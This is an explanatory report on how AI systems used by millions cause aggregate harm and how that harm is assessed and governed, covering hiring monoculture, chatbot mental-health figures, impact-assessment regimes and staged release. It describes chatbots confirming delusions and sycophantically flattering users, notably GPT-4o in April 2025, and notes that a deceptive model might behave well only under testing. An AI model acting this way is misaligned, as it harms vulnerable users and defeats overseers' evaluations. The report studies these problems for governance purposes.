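# Assessing and Governing the Harms of AI Systems Used by Millions of People

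## How small faults become large harms

Aggregate harm is the total harm that an AI system does across everyone it affects, including harm too slight or too rare to notice in any one case. It has become more important because a few systems now reach a large part of the world's population. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Other systems sort people who never chose to use them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), a paper on equal opportunity, names employment, healthcare, lending and criminal justice as fields where many institutions screen people with the same or similar models, partly because few can afford to build their own. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know when AI is affecting them, and warned that the resulting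 harms "may happen at a huge scale and very quickly".

The developer that builds such a system usually shares responsibility for it with a deployer, an organisation such as an employer, hospital or welfare agency that uses it on people. Sometimes one company fills both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### The expected count

The expected number of people harmed is exposure (the number of people who use a system or are subject to it) multiplied by the rate of harm among them. If a system seriously harms one person in 10,000 and 100 million people use it, the expected number harmed is 10,000. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of turning up no cases.

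The failure rate and the exposure have to be in the same units, and mixing units causes much confusion. Suppose a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation in a million, and each of its 100 million users holds 1,000 conversations a year. That makes 100 billion conversations and about 100,000 failures a year, although any given user's chance of experiencing one that year is only about one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't show whether the failures affect 100,000 different people or repeatedly affect a smaller number of vulnerable ones.

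### Four ways harm grows with scale

Rare, severe failures are the simplest case. A chatbot that nearly always answers sensibly will occasionally agree with a user who believes that strangers are stealing their thoughts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) points out that people send models billions of queries a day, so even very unlikely outputs will occur. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. It found severe potential for "reality distortion", which covers an assistant confirming a delusional belief or supplying fabricated information, in 0.076% of them. It calculates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The researchers chose the word "potential"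 because a user may dismiss what a chatbot tells them. Signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. The researchers regard that as a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never come back to mention it.

A decision rule can also err systematically against one group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million job applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, scored for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models used the results to determine whom to recommend. US regulators treat a hiring process as suspect when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across the whole data set, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3%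 of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes. But when the researchers analyzed each job separately, about one position in ten failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions had drawn 26% of all applications from Black applicants, or nearly 40,000. These disparities do not prove that the models erred, and the researchers did not examine whether the games predict performance at work. They did show that an average over many employers can hide disparities that matter to the people who applied for particular jobs.

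Correlated error occurs when many decisions rely on the same model, so the same mistake recurs across them. If a hiring program misjudges an applicant, that applicant loses a chance at every employer that uses it.

The hardest harm to see is a small shift in belief, skill or behaviour spread over many people. If a chatbot with 100 million users left one in a hundred with a false belief about a vaccine, a million people would be misinformed, though perhaps no single conversation would look alarming. Sharma and colleagues describe assistants writing complete romantic messages, with emojis and advice on when to send them, which users appeared to send word for word. One such message is trivial, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up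 more often than average, so a company that waits for complaints will miss them. People can disagree about whether a shift counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues would not count it as harm if people with satellite positioning lost the ability to navigate by the stars, because they would be as able as before to see the world accurately and act on their own values.

### Ten employers and one model

Correlation between employers' errors doesn't change the expected number of wrongful rejections, but it can cause the same people to be rejected everywhere. Suppose a million qualified applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten run the same model on the same information, the chance is 5%, so 50,000 applicants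 are rejected by every employer.

| Per million applicants | Ten independent judgements | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Applicants with no wrongful rejection | about 599,000 | 950,000 |
| Applicants with one to nine | about 401,000 | 0 |
| Applicants whom all ten reject | effectively 0 | 50,000 |

The total number of mistakes is the same in both cases, and more people are never wrongly rejected under the shared model, but 50,000 people are wrongly rejected by every employer. An auditor who checked any one employer would find the same 5% error rate with or without the shared model.

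Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out its theory in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). People already worried that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of a market. The paper showed that it can also lower the average quality of decisions, even without a sudden shock to the system and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each firm taken alone. Society therefore may not gain any overall accuracy to make up for the harm to those applicants.

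Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, then proposed a way to measure the lock-out. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the decisions were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates. A result of 1 means that these shared failures are as common as chance would predict. If two employers use one model that fails the same 5% of applicants at both, the result is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.05), or 20. In experiments on three standard data sets, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than chance would predict. Results were mixed for models that share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The method of adaptation made a significant difference, so models that share a component do not always fail the same people.

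Actual hiring seems to lie somewhere between the two columns of the table. Among pymetrics applicants who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% of people would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, which is also above chance. Part of the reason is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so several employers' models often used the same results.

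Nobody knows how many of these rejections were wrong, since some people may be weak candidates everywhere. To test this, Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least favoured of the 939 applicants with usable results would have been recommended by 52 models, so no one in the sample was unemployable by the vendor's own standards. But an applicant would have had to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers also compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US firms, where total rejections were almost exactly as common as independent decisions would predict. That comparison seems less informative than it first appears, because the experimenters had written the résumés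 to be equally appealing apart from the traits under study, which left employers few differences in quality to agree about.

*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) offers a theoretical case for the other side, describing a model of matching between firms and applicants in which monoculture can leave firms worse off but raise the average applicant's welfare. This is compatible with the table above, where the number of applicants who are never wrongly rejected rises from about 599,000 to 950,000 under the shared model. The disagreement is over how much weight to give the remaining 50,000 applicants.

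### Distress among users and harm from the system

The most widely cited numbers about chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* noted at the time that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, these prevalence estimates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

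The user base has grown since. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed a billion active users, up from 900 million weekly in late February, and the September figure was 1.2 billion. If the shares had stayed the same, the counts would now be about 840,000 and 1.8 million. But the shares may well have changed, because the users, the models and OpenAI's methods have all been changing, and the company warned that its estimates might change materially. Its classifiers also flag some people by mistake, which matters more the rarer the condition is. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person can appear in many weeks. Raicu also cites a warning from Steven Adler, who formerly led safety projects at OpenAI, that a company studying its own product will more readily publish favorable findings.

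Even if the figures were exact, they would measure distress among users, not how much of it the model caused. OpenAI notes that distress exists in every human society, and any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. Estimating harm requires knowing how often the model answers a distressed person badly and how often a bad answer leaves that person worse off. OpenAI published neither rate for ordinary use. It reported that responses short of its own standards had fallen by about 65% in both areas, but did not give the starting level. Its newest model met the standards in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty and cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

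OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% that Sharma's team found are similar only by coincidence. OpenAI counted ChatGPT users based on the state they seemed to be in, while Sharma's team counted Claude conversations based on what the assistant did.

The harm a bad answer does to someone is the difference between how things went for them and how they would have gone without the system (the *counterfactual*), and nobody ever observes both. Some of the 1.2 million people would have been planning suicide even if chatbots had never existed. A conversation may have pushed some people in this group closer to suicide, made no difference to others, and led others to call a crisis line. The 0.15% figure doesn't show whether the system causes more deaths than it prevents.

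In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received behavioural health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They identified 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. The chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 18 of them, and to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. The researchers suggest that early psychosis makes people especially vulnerable to a flattering chatbot. It may instead be that people whose psychosis is just beginning talk to chatbots a great deal and would have fallen ill anyway. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. It will also have missed every patient whose clinician wrote nothing about AI. The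 researchers consider their rate, 0.013% of patients, to be in line with OpenAI's 0.07%, but there is little reason to expect the two to match, since theirs counts patients whom a chatbot seemed to make worse and OpenAI's counts users who seem unwell for any reason.

Simulation can supply part of the missing comparison. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published results from conversations between 157 simulated users, many of them in crisis, and 77 variants of models from leading developers. Because the same simulated user can talk to every model, differences in the replies come from the models. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations, and the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. This is good evidence that a different model would have answered differently, but such a test can't show what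 a real person would have done with the better answer, or with no chatbot at all.

The choice of counterfactual matters just as much in hiring. Bommasani's team calculate that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have been recommended if, for the positions that failed the four-fifths test, the vendor's models had recommended them at the same rate as applications from the most successful group. This figure compares the models with equal recommendation rates. Comparing them with the human recruiters they replaced might give a larger or smaller number, since recruiters also have biases, and sometimes share them.

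### Four views of what to do

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how to govern the systems. Some want deployers and developers to assess a system before anyone may use it, and to hold it back if the likely harm is too great. Others expect real use to reveal problems that no assessment can, so they would release a system to a growing share of people in stages and correct faults quickly. Others would let the affected people refuse a system altogether. Some rely on legal responsibility, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights does when it objects that developers are too free to pass liability on to deployers. These groups disagree about whether anyone can forecast a one-in-10,000 failure before release, and whether anyone can detect and undo the harm afterwards. They also disagree about how much one person's refusal can achieve when every employer uses the same model, and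 about who should pay when nobody can show what would have happened otherwise.

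## The case for assessing harm before a system may be used

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation behind it will do about that. People who favour assessment before use want the study finished while its findings can still change or stop the release.

The argument for assessing a system before it is used starts from how quickly harm accumulates. Suppose a welfare agency decides a million claims a month with new software that wrongly refuses an extra 1% of them. That makes 10,000 wrongful refusals a month, or 60,000 if the agency takes six months to notice. The agency can pay claimants what it owes them, but it can't reverse the eviction of someone who missed rent in the meantime. Similarly, a chatbot company can replace a faulty model overnight, but that doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking a medicine on the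 old model's advice.

Changes also cost the least before an agency signs a contract, when it can still ask for different training data, choose a different supplier, or decide not to use software at all. They cost far more once the agency has moved its records and reassigned the clerks who used to do the work, and the officials who would have to admit the mistake are often the ones who approved the purchase.

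The argument for assessing harm in advance is strongest for essential services. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, and a company that loses enough users has a reason to improve. But a person who depends on a benefit has no other agency to apply to. Claimants never agreed to bear the risk, so the agency owes them a justification in advance. The agency also has the records to support one, whereas a claimant who sues later has to reconstruct what happened from a refusal letter. Studying the old process first also shows the agency how often clerks got cases wrong. If it switches everyone to the new system without knowing this, it may never find out whether the software made decisions better or worse.

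Delay can also hurt people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the welfare software has the fault described above, and that if it is sound, it will spare 1,000 people a month from mistakes that clerks now make. A two-month assessment would then allow an average of 1,800 avoidable mistakes (0.9 × 2 × 1,000). If the assessors have a 50% chance of finding and fixing the fault, they prevent an average of 3,000 wrongful refusals (0.1 × 0.5 × 60,000). If their chance is only 20%, they prevent 1,200. Waiting prevents more mistakes than it allows only if that chance is above 30%. The case for waiting therefore depends on how well anyone can foresee the fault, and on how much damage it would do before somebody caught it by other means.

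David Collingridge described why technology is hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody can foresee a technology's effects well while it is still easy to change, and by the time the effects are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive. Supporters of early assessment accept that early forecasts are imperfect but still think they are better than none.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

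These assessments are modeled on American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study how a major project would affect the environment and to publish an environmental impact statement before going ahead. It does not require them to choose the least harmful option. The US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that an agency may make an unwise decision under the act as long as the decision is informed.

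*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) adapted this procedure to software that public agencies use to make decisions. It was written for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Under the plan, an agency would first publish its own definition of an "automated decision system", so that outsiders could see what it was leaving out. It would then disclose each system's purpose, reach and timetable, assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and propose how outside researchers could examine it once it was running. The public would have time to comment, and people who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it. The agency would also have to renew the assessment periodically.

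All the disclosures would come before the agency committed to the system, while it could still negotiate and elected officials could still object. Reisman and colleagues wanted this rule to apply however an agency acquired its software, because a review tied to purchasing would miss many systems. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Seattle's police had acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant.

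European data protation law already required something similar for high-risk uses of personal data, and it covered private companies as well as public bodies. But Reisman and colleagues pointed out that organisations did not have to publish those assessments and outside researchers had no built-in role. Their hopes were fairly modest. They acknowledged that environmental statements had not solved environmental degradation, but said the statements had made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informed the public.

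*Assembling Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments across fields including the environment, human rights and privacy, and finds ten components common to all of them.

| Component | What the designers of a regime have to settle |
|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Which law or custom gives the assessment its authority |
| Actors and forum | Who has to give an account, and to whom |
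| Catalyzing event | What sets an assessment off, such as a plan to buy a system |
| Time frame | When the assessment takes place, and how often |
| Public access | How much of it outsiders can read |
| Public consultation | Whose views the assessors must seek |
| Method | How the assessors gather and weigh evidence |
| Assessors | Who does the work |
| Impacts | Which measurable effects count |
| Harms and redress | Which real injuries those measurements stand for, and who must repair them |

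The last two rows matter most for aggregate harm. An impact is what assessors have decided to measure, such as a difference between a hiring program's error rates for men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses a job. Assessors can measure an impact carefully and still miss the harm. Data & Society found that none of the algorithmic assessments then proposed or adopted adequately addressed all ten components, and warned that companies have strong economic reasons to keep the whole process internal.

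A common objection to impact assessments is that a checklist records only the harms that the people who wrote it thought of. Data & Society adds that a system can do harm while working exactly as intended. An accuracy test may reveal the risk that facial recognition will match the wrong face and lead to a wrongful arrest, but it won't reveal that perfectly accurate facial recognition can still frighten people away from a protest. The institute proposes involving more kinds of people, including community advocates and labour organisers, in deciding what to measure. That should widen the list, but it can't guarantee that anyone will think of a harm nobody has yet experienced.

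### Canada's questionnaire, step by step

Canada has a scored procedure for assessing harm before a system may be used. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, federal bodies have had to use it since the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains the current rules, as of May 2026.

A department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for the data the system uses, 52 for its likely impact on people, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. A system's total is its raw impact score. The impact questions cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible.

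Another 41 questions concern mitigation and carry up to 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 67 are for measures such as checks on data quality, audit trails, a way to appeal, and privacy protection. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels.

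The table combines the current score ranges with the main duties in the directive as it stood in 2023.

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may make it | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may make it | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it | The department's deputy head |
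| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person must make it | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II upwards, the department must also tell the people affected that it is automating the decision, and publish the expert review or a plain-language summary of it. Its duties at every level include getting legal advice before development, monitoring outcomes, and giving people a way to contest a decision. Before the system goes live, the department completes the questionnaire again to check that its answers match the system it built, and publishes that version. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

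Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 56%, or about 95 of the 169 points, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the score falls by 15% of its value, to 47.6%, and the system moves to Level II. Under the 2023 duties, a person then no longer has to make the final decision, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. With 61 mitigation points, the department would have received no deduction. Any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% can drop from Level III to Level II through this deduction.

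A reasonable argument for the deduction is that it rewards departments for building in safeguards early, but those safeguards don't necessarily replace the ones it removes. A department could collect the full 67 points for technical and procedural measures, score nothing for consultation, and still qualify. An audit trail, for example, helps an investigator work out afterwards why the software refused someone, but it doesn't put anyone in a position to stop the refusal.

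Two other features of the scoring seem hard to defend. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question chooses the option with the lowest score, which makes the system look safer if the question is about risk. The weights are also odd. A system with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions and zero everywhere else would reach only 31%, which is Level II. No real system would have that profile, but the example shows that even a system with grave effects on people needs points from other sections to score above Level II.

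The score adds up points rather than multiplying a rate of harm by the number of people exposed, so it also doesn't estimate how many people a system will harm. The guidance does suggest more frequent reviews when a system affects many clients.

Published results illustrate what the levels mean in practice. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise claims give it 30 points and Level I, so the department needed no peer review and did not have to notify anyone. An assessment by the immigration department, IRCC (2023), put another system at Level II with 52 points, so at least one expert had to review it. The department wrote in the same document that it might withhold the system's rules from the public to protect the integrity of the immigration system, so applicants could read the assessment without learning the rules that the software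 applies to them.

A checklist can improve, as this questionnaire has, but departments that used the older version scored their systems without questions that officials later added. An earlier version, preserved in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 51 risk questions, of which only two were about the algorithm. The single question about the system carried no points. The current version has nine questions about the algorithm and nine about the system. The government also revised the wording section by section in spring 2025 (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025).

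### Who can say no

Rules elsewhere differ from Canada's mainly in who assesses the harm and whether anyone outside the organisation can refuse to let the system be used. The European Union has two relevant laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. US federal agencies follow a White House memorandum, M-25-21. The MONITOR Act is a bill before the US Senate.

| Rule | Who assesses | Who sees the result | Who can say no before release |
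|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | The public | The deputy head at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV |
| AI Act, risk management | The developer | Regulators, on request | Usually only the developer |
| AI Act, Article 27 | The deployer | The national regulator | Only the deployer |
| Digital Services Act | The platform, then an outside auditor | The European Commission, and later the public | Only the platform |
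| M-25-21 | The agency | Agency officials and the White House budget office | The agency |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Independent verification organisations | A new federal regulator | The regulator |

The AI Act applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design where it can. Before the system goes on sale, the developer tests it against measures fixed in advance and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Data from actual use then feed back into the process. "Reasonably foreseeable" is broader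 than any list of questions, which partly answers the checklist objection, but in most cases the developer decides what was foreseeable. An outside body has to check some biometric systems and some products. For most other high-risk systems, the developer certifies its own compliance, and regulators can order it to correct or withdraw the system afterwards.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system will affect, what specific harms they face, who will oversee it, and what will happen if the harms occur. It must then notify the national regulator, but it does not need the regulator's approval. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes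 this as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price certain insurance, but not to ordinary private employers. If the 156 employers that used pymetrics's hiring models had all been private European firms, none would have owed applicants this assessment, although the vendor would have had to manage the risks of a high-risk system.

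None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but on 24 July the EU published an amending law that postponed them. The law came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a machine. Duties for the second group had been due to begin in August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Systems already on the market when the duties begin can also get a grace period.

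The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to three problems. The technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late, several national authorities were not ready, and the burden on companies was heavier than expected. Critics of the AI Act regard the duties themselves as excessive. The EU's reasons support a narrower conclusion, that the duties were due to take effect before the standards and authorities were ready. Even if the duties are well designed, a developer can't easily show that it meets a standard that nobody has written.

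Whether the duties are excessive depends heavily on how many people use the system. If a thorough assessment costs €500,000, that is €5 per user for a system with 100,000 users and half a cent per user for one with 100 million. A small firm can reasonably object to a fixed cost of that size, and the amending law extends some of the Act's relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. For systems that serve millions, the cost hardly seems a serious objection, but the delay to useful systems may be one, for the reasons given in the welfare example.

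The same regulation makes one kind of assessment easier. A deployer can't test whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already gave developers of high-risk systems a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias. The new regulation extends this exception to deployers, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems where strictly necessary, on the ground that biased eligibility tools can keep whole groups from public services. The regulation also bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, including systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose developers lack adequate safeguards.

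The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines designated by the Commission, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their "systemic risks" every year. They must also do so before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children, and users' physical and mental well-being. This is closer to assessing aggregate harm than anything in the AI Act, because platforms have to consider effects on society as well as on individuals. An independent auditor checks each company's compliance every year. The public sees the assessment only after the audit, with confidential material removed. The Commission can't veto a launch in advance, but it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

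The EU adopted this law shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and it doesn't fit chatbots well. A chatbot inside a designated platform counts as one of the platform's features. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok before adding Grok's functions to the platform. A stand-alone chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates it as a platform or a search engine. ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. A designation limited to search might leave out the conversations that raise the most concern, those with suicidal or delusional users, because they often involve no web search.

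M-25-21 governs what US federal agencies do with AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025. It calls a system "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For such systems agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and adverse effects
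- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight
- offer affected people a remedy or appeal
- seek feedback from users and the public

The assessment has to cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. A reviewer from the same agency who did not work on the system examines it, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small pilots can be exempt. Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses but do not have to publish the assessments.

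Only the MONITOR Act would give an outside regulator a general power to refuse a model's release. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on 3 December 2026 (press release, Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for the most advanced models. A developer would need approval before releasing one, and independent verification organisations would test models for a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The paper compares the Act with two other bills that would also let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even the companies' own staff use them, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

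Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in 2026 at the government's request. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. An informal arrangement like this can stop a release, but outsiders have no published standard for judging the decision.

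Supporters of licensing disagree about who should do the testing. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* favors the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, because direct government regulation is familiar and its mechanics are clear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework that relies on private assessors, says that with only about five companies at the frontier, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. But it adds that CAISI could enforce a testing requirement only to the extent that it had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. A regulator might manage that for five companies, but it could not do so for every hospital, employer and welfare office that builds a service on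 their models. A model that passed its own test may still do harm in one of those services.

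## The case for releasing in stages and correcting quickly

In a staged release, a developer gives a new system to a small share of users, checks how it works, and then extends it to more. People who favour this approach accept that a model can pass its tests and still do harm in a hospital or welfare office. They would have the developer find and fix such faults during limited real use, since more testing in advance would probably keep missing them.

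OpenAI, the best-known advocate of releasing in stages, calls the approach iterative deployment. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore treated its early systems more cautiously than their power warranted, and at first held back the text generator GPT-2 for fear of malicious uses. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the current one.

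The main argument is that use reveals harms nobody would have predicted. A few hundred testers can't think of everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask. After it began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had learned things about misuse that it could not have learned any other way. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, make a similar point about the most dangerous models. They want thorough testing before release but expect it to miss things, because some risks arise only when a model interacts with other software or determined attackers, some take time to develop, and a deceptive model might behave well only while it is being tested.

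Software is also unusually easy to withdraw or fix after release. A carmaker that finds a fault has to get every car into a garage, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for everyone within hours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest milder options than shutting the model down, such as blocking particular users, limiting how many answers the model gives per hour, filtering its output, or forbidding certain uses. All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep running a copy.

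Staged release also reduces the benefits lost to delay, because some people get access early. The rest still wait, so a very slow release loses almost as much as a long assessment. OpenAI adds that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and to put regulation in place. But if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, the company says it would probably test the model in a controlled setting, and might restrict it to trusted users.

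### The steps from testing to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to ChatGPT in spring 2025. The first four rows of this table follow that description, and the last three cover what happens after a model passes these checks.

| Step | What happens | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | The developer scores the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts | Weaker mathematics, coding or chat, and any other fault that has a test | Faults that nobody has written a test for |
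| Expert testing | Staff who know the intended behaviour talk with the model at length | An odd tone or manner that no score captures | Rare failures, since a few people can hold only so many conversations |
| Safety tests | Testers make malicious requests and ask high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide | Dangerous help, and bad answers to known kinds of question | Harm that builds up over weeks of ordinary conversation |
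| Small A/B test | Randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one | Common changes in ratings and usage | Rare harm, slow harm, and faults that users enjoy |
| Wider release | The developer raises the share of users in steps | Less common harm, and overloaded servers | Harm that takes longer to appear than a stage lasts |
| Monitoring | Staff watch complaints, usage and samples of conversations | Faults that users report or staff search for | Everything else |
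| Rollback | The developer restores an earlier version | Nothing new, but it stops further exposure | Harm already done, and faults that the earlier version shares |

Internet companies developed the middle stages of this sequence long before chatbots. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes the practice at LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. On average, a new feature went through four stages of about six days each. Xu, Duan and Huang thought staff were misusing the early stages by leaving a feature at 5% of users in the hope of a statistically significant result. A small early stage limits the damage if something is badly wrong, but it gives an imprecise estimate of the feature's effect. If a share *q* of users gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is smallest when *q* is one half. For the same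 total number of users, the margin of error at 5% is about 2.3 times as wide as at 50%.

They therefore advise moving to 50% of users as soon as the risk looks small and staying there for at least a week, because a one-day trial over-represents heavy users and some reactions to a new feature wear off. Going slowly can also do more damage. Two weeks at 10% expose people to a bad feature as much as 1.4 days of full release would. Two days at 50% are equivalent to one day of full release and may be more likely to reveal the fault. LinkedIn sometimes also kept about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to see whether the effects lasted.

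This advice suits a company whose usual bad outcome is lost revenue. A chatbot company takes a bigger risk if it moves half its users to a new model because nothing went wrong with the first 5%, since that group may have been too small to reveal a rare but severe harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

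OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each update involves reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe, and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it also changed memory and how fresh the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

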